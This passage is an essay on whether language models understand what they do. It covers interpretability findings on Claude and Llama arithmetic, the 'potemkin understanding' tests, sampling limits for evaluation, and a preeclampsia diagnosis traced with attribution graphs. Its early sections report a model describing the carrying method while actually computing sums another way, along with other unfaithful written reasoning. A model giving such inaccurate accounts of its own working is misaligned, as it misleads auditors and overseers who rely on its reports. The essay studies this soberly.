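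They attribute the mismatch to the two ways in which the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. No text describes the resulting method. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, say that the model can perform the sum and explain it, but that the two abilities "are not integrated".

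The reply about carrying gives a perfectly good reason to accept 95, but it is false as a report of what happened. How bad this looks depends on which of the two one takes "How did you get that?" to request. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model had a true report available and withheld it, so this is not a case of knowing one thing and saying another. It resembles the platypus example, in which a model gave a correct explanation that might have had little to do with how it reached its answer.

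A person who sees at once that the answer is 95 might also describe the carrying method out of habit. But people who can explain a method can usually use it, so a teacher who hears a pupil explain carrying expects the pupil to add that way. This model's explanation is no evidence about how it adds.

### Eight months after June

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier research had shown that language models arrange the months, weekdays and hours each in a circle inside the network. The obvious guess was that the model would count round the circle of twelve months, much as the small network counted round its circles of 113.

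When asked which month is eight months after June, one language model turns June into 6 and adds 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum. It turns 14 into February only later.

The addition again uses circles, this time repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, which suit the decimal system and are unrelated to calendars. On the circle of 5, the sum 14 has the same position as 4, 9, 19 and 24. The circle of 2 separates even from odd, which rules out 9 and 19. The circle of 20 then rules out 4 and 24. The circle of 100 could in principle identify the sum alone, but neighbouring numbers lie very close together on it. When the researchers switched off only the two units that deal with odd and even, the model began to favour the months on either side of the right one.

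In one layer of the network, 28 units, about 0.2% of those in their part of the layer, do most of the computation for addition. Switching off these 28 cut the model's accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. The model uses nearly the same units for questions about months, weekdays and hours, though not always all 28.

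The researchers also took the internal activity that represents the answer to 6 + 8 and put it into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the activity for "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never answered with a month.

These swaps also showed where the model goes wrong. It got 82% of the months questions right for intervals of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the count ran past December. The tests also included longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, for which the correct sum is 30. Among the months questions the model got wrong, 63% of the swaps still produced the correct sum. So the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

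Queloz and Beckmann argue that a general mechanism like this gives us reason to trust the model on new cases, so long as the model keeps using the mechanism and the mechanism determines the answer. The wrong months show how important that condition is. Someone who had studied only the 28 units would have expected the model to do better on questions about months than it does. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February, and they did not study subtraction or any other model. They were also surprised to find that the model couldn't do sums modulo 12 when asked directly.

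### Two readers who accept all of this

The claim that a model understands addition could mean several things. One is that the model produces its answers using a procedure that works for sums that were not in its training data. For the small network, this is about as well established as anything in this field. For the two language models, it is largely true within the range the researchers tested.

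Suppose two readers, Nora and Paul, accept every result above. Nora says that Claude 3.5 Haiku understands addition, and Paul says that it doesn't.

They may be disagreeing about how general the procedure is. The tests on Claude covered numbers of at most two digits. Nora may expect the same paths to cope with seven-digit numbers, while Paul expects them to fail. That is a disagreement about the model, and testing it on a few thousand sums would do much to settle it. Paul may also mean more by "addition" than getting sums right. Perhaps he wants the model to recognise that subtracting 59 from 95 must give 36. In that case he and Nora have different abilities in mind, which they can test separately. But if they agreed on how the model handles every length of number and every related task, any remaining dispute would be about how much ability is enough.

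Paul might say instead that the procedure is the wrong kind because it combines a memorised table with a rough guess. Queloz and Beckmann think this is a mistake, because each part makes up for what the other lacks, so the combination can be sound even though neither part would be reliable alone. This is one instance of their wider thesis that many mechanisms working in parallel produce a model's answers. The schoolbook method also relies on memorisation, since a pupil who carries the 1 has to remember that 6 and 9 make 15. If Paul objects to memorised tables as such, his objection also applies to most pupils.

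A better reason for treating the pupil differently is that she can say what she did. Paul may hold that a person understands a method only if her explanation of it matches what she does. Nora already accepts that Claude's explanation didn't match what it did, so if they drop the word "understands", they seem to have nothing left to argue about.

Nora and Paul may still disagree about a fact, though, because the explanation and the graph predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry will answer 85 to 36 + 59, but won't make that mistake with 32 + 57, where there is nothing to carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit will be wrong by ten whenever the estimate is too far off in either direction, whether or not there is anything to carry. It could answer 105 to the first sum and 79 to the second. If Nora thinks the mismatch has no practical consequences, and Paul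 expects it to mislead anyone who looks for the model's errors, they can check by collecting the model's wrong answers.

Suppose Paul and Nora have done all this and agree about which sums the model gets right, how it gets them, what it says about them and what mistakes it makes. Paul might still say that nothing understands addition unless there is something it is like to grasp a sum. That would be a real disagreement if he and Nora differed about whether the model experiences anything, but it would no longer be about arithmetic, and no further detail about the 28 units or the two paths would bear on it. If he makes no such claim, they disagree only about how to use the word "understand". Queloz and Beckmann argue that the question of understanding is not merely verbal, because people need to answer it to decide which outputs to trust. A later section examines their argument using a medical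 diagnosis, where far less is known about the mechanism.

It is hard to find a decision that depends on whether we say a model "knows" or "understands" addition. A bookkeeper who wants a model to total her invoices needs its error rate on similar invoices, and she can give it a calculator if the rate is too high. A teacher who wants an explanation of the schoolbook method can use Claude's reply, because the method it describes is correct.

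An auditor has more reason to worry, because if she treats a model's account of its working as a record of how it reached a figure, she may approve a sound method that the model never used. She could ask for the working before the answer. The model would then produce the answer with the written steps already in its context, so they could play a part in the calculation. Even then she should check the steps against the figure, because Lindsey and colleagues found other cases in which a model's written reasoning did not match what happened inside it.

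## Defining a concept correctly and then misusing it

A language model can explain a rule correctly and then break it. People who say that a pupil understands something are usually predicting that, because she has answered a few good questions, she will probably be able to answer the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that prediction holds for language models. The title refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

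### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an examiner can test whether a pupil understands haikus without asking about every poem that might be one, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get that line wrong in every haiku they write.

They express this idea formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

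if f is in Fₕ, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept gets every question in the set right.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. Then a keystone set needs only one question, such as whether a certain 5-8-5 poem about snow is a haiku, because both groups will say yes and everyone else will say no. But a system that accepted only poems about frogs would also say no, so it would pass the test without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and each text that such a system gets wrong is a potemkin. An exam written for people is safe to use on models if models can misunderstand things only in the ways people do.

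### From the definition to the poem

The experiment tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers treated a correct definition as evidence of understanding, since people who can define a haiku can usually recognise and write one. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of further questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly.

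| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Generate | Write a game in which both players have a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a piece missing | 0.40 | 40% |

(One version of the paper prints 0.44 for classification, but the seven models' rates in it average 0.55.)

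The last two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled that rate. A system that tosses a coin gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling gives it a rate of 1. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the doubled figure is the share of questions on which it guessed. But if it makes occasional mistakes about things it can usually do, doubling exaggerates the problem. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the scaling inflates the numbers. It then halves all three columns, although the researchers doubled only the first, which makes the models look better at writing and editing than they were.

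In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It was then asked to fill the gap after "Lies a lonely cat, sitting" in the third line of an ABAB poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o wrote "soft". When Mancoridis and colleagues asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. They say that no human would give this combination of answers. "Soft" does sound rather like "frost" and "lost", so perhaps the neighbouring lines influenced the choice.

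### Slips, extra conditions and doubtful marks

A person who understands the ABAB rhyme scheme might still write a bad line in a hurry, and the models' failures might have been slips of this kind. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as a correct definition. They then counted the concept as understood if the model got ten more classifications right, but results improved only modestly.

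With people, each right answer tends to rule out another misconception, so a pupil who has answered several questions correctly is much more likely to get the next ten right. The small improvement suggests that the models' errors don't follow this pattern, but random slips would look the same. A model that randomly slipped on one question in ten would get all of the next ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), no matter how many it had already passed. The result is better evidence that forecasting from earlier answers fails than that the models have strange concepts.

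Queloz and Beckmann list four possible causes of the bad rhyme. The machinery for rhyming may be absent, present but unused, used wrongly, or used correctly and then overridden by something else. They point out that we can't tell which from the answers alone. The right repair depends on the cause. Asking the model to list words that rhyme with "out" before it fills the gap should help if the machinery is present but unused, but won't if it is absent.

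Some failures may have had little to do with the concept. The writing task imposed extra conditions, such as a theme, a required word, or a payoff table with no repeated numbers. A model could write a valid example of a zero-sum game and still fail because it used the number 4 twice. Two models failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those on psychological biases. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so each of these extreme results is based on about ten answers.

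The marking is also open to question. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. The models' doubled error rates on these posts were between 0.62 and 0.82, higher than for game theory. In one editing task, a woman described her boyfriend's hour-long rant about an actress. The model had to add a line making it obvious that the post did not show naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people are more selfish than oneself. It suggested "Maybe he's just having a bad day, and it's not that deep." Careful graders could easily disagree about whether that line is enough.

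The LessWrong post also points out that students memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Its writer guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with selected mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The cat poem is a convincing example, but a few striking mistakes don't show how often someone who can define accismus (pretending to refuse what one wants) would miss an example of it. The size of the gap between people and models will remain unknown until somebody gives the same questions to people who have defined the concepts correctly.

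### A model that marks its own work

Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for failures that could be detected without a human grader. They had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether its own text was an example. If a model had a consistent but mistaken idea of slant rhyme, its two answers would agree. The answers disagreed in 11% of cases overall, which the paper doubles and reports as 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in fewer than 2%.

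This is a problem for the formal account, in which a system has one interpretation f that always gives the same text the same value. GPT-4o in effect accepted "soft" as a valid ending when it filled the gap and rejected it when asked about the rhyme. It may have had no single interpretation of ABAB, right or wrong.

A second automatic test started from questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model got one right, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and then mark its answers. The researchers also had it put a subtle error into an answer, to test whether it would detect the error. Claude, for example, correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer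 wrong.

On average, the models' marks were wrong by this standard 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling). Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a disagreement means either the answer or the mark was wrong, and the test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake in both. This argument can support the 31% but not the doubled figure, which isn't a share of anything. Even the 31% may include faults other than misunderstanding. If a model fails to plant an error and later marks the unchanged answer as correct, the test counts a failure, although the model may understand the subject.

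### Newer models, and a pattern in the errors

These models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have replaced most of them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from late 2025 or 2026, so we can infer little from these rates about current chatbots. The closest newer evidence is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), which reports that models can tell when someone uses a term in the wrong context, but often miss that a definition is incomplete and sometimes reject correct ones. A model's ability to write a good definition may therefore be weak evidence that it can even judge one.

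Models' errors may still follow patterns, though not the same patterns as people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is. A person who has learned the code wouldn't have this weakness, so examiners have reason to test for it in models but not in people. With enough such findings, researchers might be able to write keystone sets for models, and a few questions would again be enough.

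### The price of assuming nothing

Without such findings, a tester has to ask many more questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, worked out how many. Theirs is an ability-based account, on which a system understands a domain if it answers the domain's questions well enough. They specify the questions, how likely each is to come up, and a score between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, including "I don't know". An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". The system understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

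1. Its average score is at least the passing grade, for example 0.7.
2. The probability of a ridiculous answer is below a very low limit, for example 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

The second condition reflects people's expectation that someone who understands arithmetic may make mistakes but won't say that 7 × 8 is a colour.

Most domains have far too many questions to ask, so the tester draws a random sample. For the average score, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a standard result from probability theory, based on the quantity

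d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Here x is the average on the sample and y is a possible value of the true average over the whole domain. With n questions and an accepted risk of error δ, the tester can rule out every y below x for which d(x, y) is greater than ln(1/δ)/n. Suppose a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions and the tester accepts a 5% risk. The limit is then ln(20)/100, or about 0.03, so the tester can rule out any true average below 0.81, and 100 questions are more than enough to show that the system's true average exceeds 0.7.

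Ridiculous answers are much harder to rule out, because they are rare. If a system gives one with probability r, it will get through n questions without any with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

For r = 0.0005 and n = 1,000, this probability is 61%, so a clean record on 1,000 questions means little. The probability falls to 5% only at about 6,000 questions. If a person marks the answers at $10 each, the test costs $60,000, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the model changes. If the model gives three ridiculous answers, even 10,000 questions are not enough.

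Leyton-Brown and Shoham think explanations can reduce the number of test questions needed. If a system explains a multiplication by giving a procedure that works for every multiplication, the tester learns how it would answer all of them. Suppose half the domain is multiplication and half is literature. The tester can accept the procedure and ask only about literature. Because literature is half the domain, a ridiculous-answer rate of 0.001 there keeps the overall rate at 0.0005. About 3,000 literature answers with no ridiculous ones will show this.

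The saving depends on two assumptions that Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit are optimistic: that the system used the procedure it described, and that it would use that procedure on every question to which it applies. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of carrying violates the first assumption, and GPT-4o's explanation of the ABAB rhyme scheme violates the second. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only unambiguous procedures, such as a piece of code, rather than any plausible explanation. An engineer who has the code can run it herself without assuming anything about what the model would do.

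They concluded in 2024 that language models understood only very narrow domains, such as the names of capital cities. That verdict, too, is about older models, and it depends heavily on the limit they set for ridiculous answers. A tester who allowed one ridiculous answer in 50 would have credited the same models with understanding more.

### What passing the bar examination forecasts

Mancoridis and colleagues call what the models showed an "illusion of understanding". But the failed forecast about the gap in the poem could also mean that the word "understand" carries an assumption about people that doesn't transfer to models. This second conclusion fits the evidence better, because denying understanding also leads to wrong forecasts. Someone who hears that a pupil doesn't understand ABAB won't expect her to define it correctly or to notice that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but GPT-4o did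 both.

GPT-4o does not understand slant rhyme under the formal definition, because its answers differ from f\*, the correct interpretation of the concept. But a single wrong answer is enough to fail this definition, so hardly any person understands slant rhyme by the same standard.

Queloz and Beckmann prefer to call the rhyme case "polyphonic" understanding, by which they mean that several mechanisms work side by side without full coordination. They accept the same three answers as Mancoridis and colleagues, so the choice between "polyphonic" and "illusion" is verbal unless the two sides make different predictions, which they might. If the model has nothing beyond the definition, no prompt should get it to apply the definition reliably, whereas if Queloz and Beckmann are right, better coordination between existing mechanisms could be enough. Researchers can test this without using either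 label. They can also measure how often people who pass a keystone go on to fail, which the LessWrong writer and Mancoridis and colleagues could dispute without the word "understand".

Other tests that researchers borrow from psychology rest on the same assumption. Riemer et al. (2025), in *Position*, report that a model may do well at predicting what another agent will do, which they call "literal" theory of mind, but badly at adapting its own behaviour to that agent, which they call "functional" theory of mind. A tester would be surprised to find this gap in a person.

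The assumption can mislead a law firm. A graduate who has passed the bar examination may have odd gaps in her knowledge, but the firm has a fair idea of what those gaps look like, so it can expect her to check a lease. GPT-4's high score on the examination is good evidence of how it would do on similar questions, but doesn't show whether it can check a lease.

The firm can find out by having its lawyers check the model's work on randomly chosen leases. If they find no serious errors in 300 leases, the firm can be 95% confident that the model makes serious errors in fewer than 1% of similar leases. Lowering that limit to one in 2,000 would require checking about 6,000 leases and finding no serious errors, and it may then be cheaper to have a lawyer read every lease. A harder bar examination would not help much, since a high score would still mainly show how well the model answers examination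 questions.

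## Avoid the words, keep them or redefine them: three proposals tried on a medical diagnosis

A doctor who gets an unexpected suggestion from a model has to decide about one patient, often quickly, whereas a law firm can check a sample of leases before it relies on a model. Some philosophers think the doctor can't decide sensibly without asking whether the model understands the disease. Others would rather she described the model without such words, or used them only as a convenience for predicting what it will say next. One answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku helps compare these proposals, because researchers have traced part of the mechanism that produced it.

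### One more symptom to ask about

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a short description of a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and a blood test showed slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if the doctor could ask about only one. The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, which the description never mentioned. Preeclampsia is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that raises blood pressure.

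A system could reach "visual disturbances" because the phrase often follows words like "gestation" and "headache" in medical text. Or it could get from the symptoms to a likely disease, and from the disease to its other symptoms. The attribution graph, a kind of diagram researchers also used to trace Claude's addition, showed the second route. Features for pregnancy, and to a lesser extent for blood pressure, activated a group of features that respond to text about preeclampsia. That group then activated features for other symptoms of the disease. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, were active at the same time.

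The model's answer depended on the preeclampsia features. When the researchers suppressed them, the features for preeclampsia's symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder trouble.

This was an easy case, with textbook symptoms and one obvious diagnosis, and a harder case gave a less clear result. For a 45-year-old man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which helps to distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. But his symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for the second condition, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two. They report that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more medically sound than others. They also warn against taking the preeclampsia result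 as a reason to trust medical answers without a human expert.

### Describing the answer without mental words

The advice to avoid mental words is much older than language models. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding, or to pick a name that describes what the loop does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. According to Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), Melanie Mitchell has revived the phrase in her writing about reasoning models.

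"Preeclampsia feature" is a mnemonic too. But Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they ran the suppression experiments, so the results could have proved them wrong. The change to decreased appetite is what one would expect if the label was right. They also write that the features show the model is "thinking about" preeclampsia (the quotation marks are theirs), but the experiment supports that claim less. McDermott might have accepted the claim that a group of features that respond to text about preeclampsia became active on this description, and that the model's suggestion depended on them.

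In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) was concerned with how everyone, including the public, talks about these systems. He recommended that people who say a model "knows" or "thinks" something keep reminding themselves how it works. In his terms, the doctor is really asking which words are likely to follow a description like this one, given the statistics of human writing. He also distinguished the bare model, which only returns probabilities, from the system around it, which picks the tokens and takes turns with a user. In his view, the bare model can encode knowledge, such as the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but it doesn't literally believe it any more than an encyclopedia does.

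This is an accurate reminder, but it doesn't help the doctor. The model would also have been predicting likely words if it had suggested asking about the woman's shoe size. McDermott's kind of description is more useful to the doctor because it identifies something a bad answer might lack.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that when he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for them where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He was correcting the many readers who took him to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. He argues that the word is most naturally used in situations where somebody finds something out. A person who says a pot is full of water can walk over, look in and change what she says if she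 was wrong. A simple chatbot can't, so he would not use "belief" of it without qualification, however well it talks. The word fits better as developers add vision, web searches, the ability to run code and perhaps a robot's body.

By this standard, the system that read one paragraph about a pregnant woman is a poor candidate for having beliefs about her. A system that could order a urine test and drop preeclampsia from its list if the result was normal would be a better one, even if it contained the same network. Shanahan's question is therefore about what the whole system can do to correct itself, and the attribution graph doesn't show that.

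He also suggests that people can use mental words fairly safely if they treat the model as playing a role. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach because it separates fluent talk from any claim about an inner self. Claude would then be playing a clinician who suspects preeclampsia. But an actor's lines could come from a good doctor or a bad one, so the patient still couldn't tell from this description whether the diagnosis is reliable.

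### Do the words affect the people who read them?

The practical case for avoiding mental words depends on their effect on people. If "Claude suspects preeclampsia" leads a doctor to accept bad advice she would otherwise question, that is a good reason to reword it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* states that human-like cues can shape users' beliefs and responses. But those cues include a chatbot's own manner, so a chatbot that writes "I'm concerned about her blood pressure" may affect a doctor regardless of the words researchers use to describe it.

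Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They are concerned with how the assumptions behind these terms affect research. For example, people who assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language may not look for other ways to make it reason. Assuming that tests designed for people also suit models makes a model's bar examination score misleading. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that the terms are often useful. Their count shows how widespread the vocabulary is, but it can't show that the vocabulary caused anyone to overlook an idea.

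A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same right and wrong suggestions. One group would read that the model "suspects" or "understands" a disease, and the other would read that a trained network produced the text. If both groups accepted the wrong suggestions equally often, changing the vocabulary would do little to protect patients.

### Keeping the words because they predict

Shanahan doesn't object to using such words casually. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, and this does no harm because nobody takes it literally. Such talk relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do.

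van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend this strategy for language models. If a woman is running towards a bus stop, an onlooker who assumes that she wants to catch the bus can predict that she will wave at the driver. He doesn't need to know anything about her muscles or her brain. According to van Dijk and colleagues, that usefulness is all the justification that anyone has for ascribing mental states to other people, and the same standard should apply to machines. A Mars rover mostly fails it, because engineers who want to land one need physics. A chatbot often passes, because mental words help a user to phrase a request, explain an error ("it has confused the two drugs") or ask how sure the model is.

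For the pregnant patient, "Claude suspects preeclampsia" is a short description that supports several predictions. Claude should name preeclampsia if asked for the likely diagnosis, mention protein in the urine if asked for a useful test, and look for another explanation if the doctor adds that the patient is not pregnant after all. The first prediction is right, since the model went on to write that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia. The model's runner-up answer supports the second. The third is plausible because the pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia group.

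An engineer could make the same predictions from "a group of features became active", but she would need to know what the features are connected to. A doctor can make them from the word "suspects", because she has been predicting what people who suspect things will do all her life.

The same habit can mislead her. Someone who hears Claude explain how to carry the 1 will expect it to add that way, and it doesn't. The shorthand works where a model resembles a person in the relevant respect, but she can't tell from the shorthand where the resemblance ends. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They point out that scientists want things besides successful everyday predictions, such as explanations that fit with other theories, and so may reasonably avoid mental words that other people use. They also say that they are explaining when it makes sense to describe models in this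 way, not telling anyone to do so.

One of their arguments is too broad, because some denials that a model has "real" understanding can be tested. They hold that all such denials are claims about states that nobody can observe from outside, in people or in machines. That may be right if the critic means experience. But a critic may mean that the model only links words with other words and never represents the disease. Lindsey and colleagues tested a claim of this kind by suppressing the preeclampsia features.

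In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a defence of AI cognition, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the stronger claim that such ascriptions are literally true. On their view, "Claude suspects preeclampsia" can be true in the same way as "Dr Lee suspects preeclampsia", and not just useful to say. Someone who takes the intentional stance could make the same predictions about what Claude will write next, so testing those predictions can't show which view is right.

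The word "literally" might still make a difference. If it implies that Claude's suspicion will combine with everything else it believes and guide all its advice, as Dr Lee's would, then it adds predictions that can turn out wrong. It might also affect who can be blamed. A doctor who suspects preeclampsia and doesn't tell her patient has wronged her, but it is much less clear that anyone could be blamed on the basis of a suspicion that is only a useful fiction. If "literally" implies none of this, people who defend the literal view and people who use the shorthand seem to disagree only about that word.

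### Can the doctor decide without the concept?

Queloz and Beckmann think all of these people have missed something. They describe three camps:

- Anthropomorphisers, such as Cappelen and Dever, freely apply words like "understanding" to language models.
- Deflationists prefer mathematical and statistical terms. Queloz and Beckmann put Shanahan here, although he had already written that he did not endorse reductionist views.
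- Indifferentists care only whether the output is good, and regard the question of understanding as idle.

Their reply to the indifferentists is that somebody has to decide which outputs to trust. A doctor with a puzzling patient wants to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments hang together or is parroting medical language. Their reply to the deflationists, which they call the reintroduction argument, goes roughly like this:

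1. The doctor has to decide whether to trust the diagnosis.
2. A mathematical description of the network is equally true whether the diagnosis is good or absurd, so it can't help her.
3. She therefore has to distinguish pattern-matching that follows the structure of the disease from pattern-matching that follows superficial regularities in text.
4. That distinction does the work of the distinction between understanding and parroting, so she has reintroduced the concept under another name.

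To support the last step, they match each question she might ask about the model with a philosophical account of understanding.

| What the doctor might ask | The account it matches |
|---|---|
| Does the diagnosis depend on the things that would change the disease? | Understanding is a grasp of causes and of what would happen if they were different |
| Does the model still succeed when the case is reworded or new? | Understanding is a set of abilities |
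| Do its answers about complications and treatment fit the diagnosis? | Understanding is seeing connections |
| Has it reduced many cases to an underlying rule? | Understanding is unification |

The second step is right about descriptions like "matrix multiplication". The doctor couldn't tell from a list of sums alone, even a complete one, whether Claude had taken a sensible route from symptoms to disease. But McDermott had already given programmers who avoid mental words a better option than listing sums, which is to describe what the part does. So the argument depends on the last two steps, and on the assumption that the doctor can't bypass those steps by checking how often the model has been right.

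### The answer on track records

Queloz and Beckmann consider this option and reject it. A model may score 95% on a set of diagnostic questions by using shortcuts that fail on real patients. The doctor could look instead at how the model did on real cases like this one, but which cases are like this one depends on what causes the patient's symptoms, and she consulted the model because she didn't know that. They conclude that only something that persists inside the model from one case to the next can justify trusting it on a new one.

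The part about similar cases is the weakest. A doctor can choose past cases by what she can observe, without knowing the cause. Suppose a hospital takes the records of 200 women who arrived in the last third of pregnancy with pain in the upper abdomen. It gives the model what the doctors knew at the time, and the question the model suggests points towards the final diagnosis in 188 cases, or 94%. The true rate probably lies between about 90% and 97%. If the new patient has the same pain at the same stage of pregnancy, this is evidence about her case, whatever disease she turns out to have. Hospitals can measure the error rate of a blood test in the same way, by trying it on everyone who comes in with a certain complaint.

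The new patient may be unusual even among these women. If she also has a rare blood disorder, for example, the records may include nobody like her, and the 94% could mislead. This objection has some force, since doctors are most likely to consult a model about unusual patients. But evidence from inside the model has the same limitation. If researchers found that the model used a good circuit in 200 earlier cases, the doctor could rely on that finding only if her patient's case was similar enough for the model to use the circuit again.

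She could avoid this difficulty by having someone trace the model's answer about her own patient. But the resulting graph would depend only on the network and its input text, so two women with identical notes would get identical graphs, even if one had preeclampsia and the other gallstones. The graph can show that the model reached a suggestion by a medically sensible route, but finding out how often that route leads to the right disease requires records of real patients.

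Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that the largest models are also too complicated to trace in full. For these models, they suggest trying difficult new cases, rewording a case in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and changing details that should. They call the results a hint, not conclusive evidence. These all test reliability, though, and a doctor using a commercial chatbot will rarely be able to run any other kind of test.

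Looking inside a model is most useful for finding out which tests to run. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did well, but partly because certain actors' names tended to appear with one verdict or the other, and swapping the name often reversed its verdict. Its track record on similar reviews would still have looked excellent. Anyone could swap the names without looking inside the network, but somebody has to think of that test first, and a graph showing that an actor's name contributed to the verdict would be a strong clue. In a hospital, the clue might be that the name of a ward was activating the preeclampsia features.

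### One answer from many mechanisms

Even if the doctor does need a concept of understanding, Queloz and Beckmann argue against the anthropomorphisers that the ordinary one is unsuitable. People assume that a person's abilities to explain something, do it and spot mistakes in it all come from one source. In a language model, they say, an answer usually comes from many mechanisms of uneven quality. They compare the network to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes that earlier jurors left and add their own, some expert and some foolish. Nobody presides, but the jury has to return one verdict on the last day.

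The diagnosis shows this on a small scale, since "the" preeclampsia feature is a group of features with slightly different contents. In other cases, a model reaches one answer by several routes. When Claude completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", one route goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Routes can also replace each other. GPT-2 has parts that supply "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone, and if researchers suppress one of them, others later in the network take over. Other researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, penalising each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found several sets with very little overlap.

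Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. One circuit correctly determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms respond to how implausible the argument sounds, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions. In a bracket-matching task, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

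These findings suggest that researchers can't conclude a model is guessing just because one good circuit they know of is inactive, since another good circuit may be active. A procedure can also be sound even if one part of it is a crude rule of thumb, as Claude's addition showed.

Queloz and Beckmann also reinterpret the taxi network from Vafa's 2024 study, whose routes implied a Manhattan full of impossible streets. In forthcoming work with a colleague, they say they recovered an accurate map from the network's internal activity. On unusually long trips and detours, the network represents the taxi's position on that map too weakly, so noise can make the wrong intersection active and produce an illegal turn. If other researchers confirm this, a network can contain a good map and still produce bad routes, and engineers would know that the map didn't need fixing.

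### Sound circuitry

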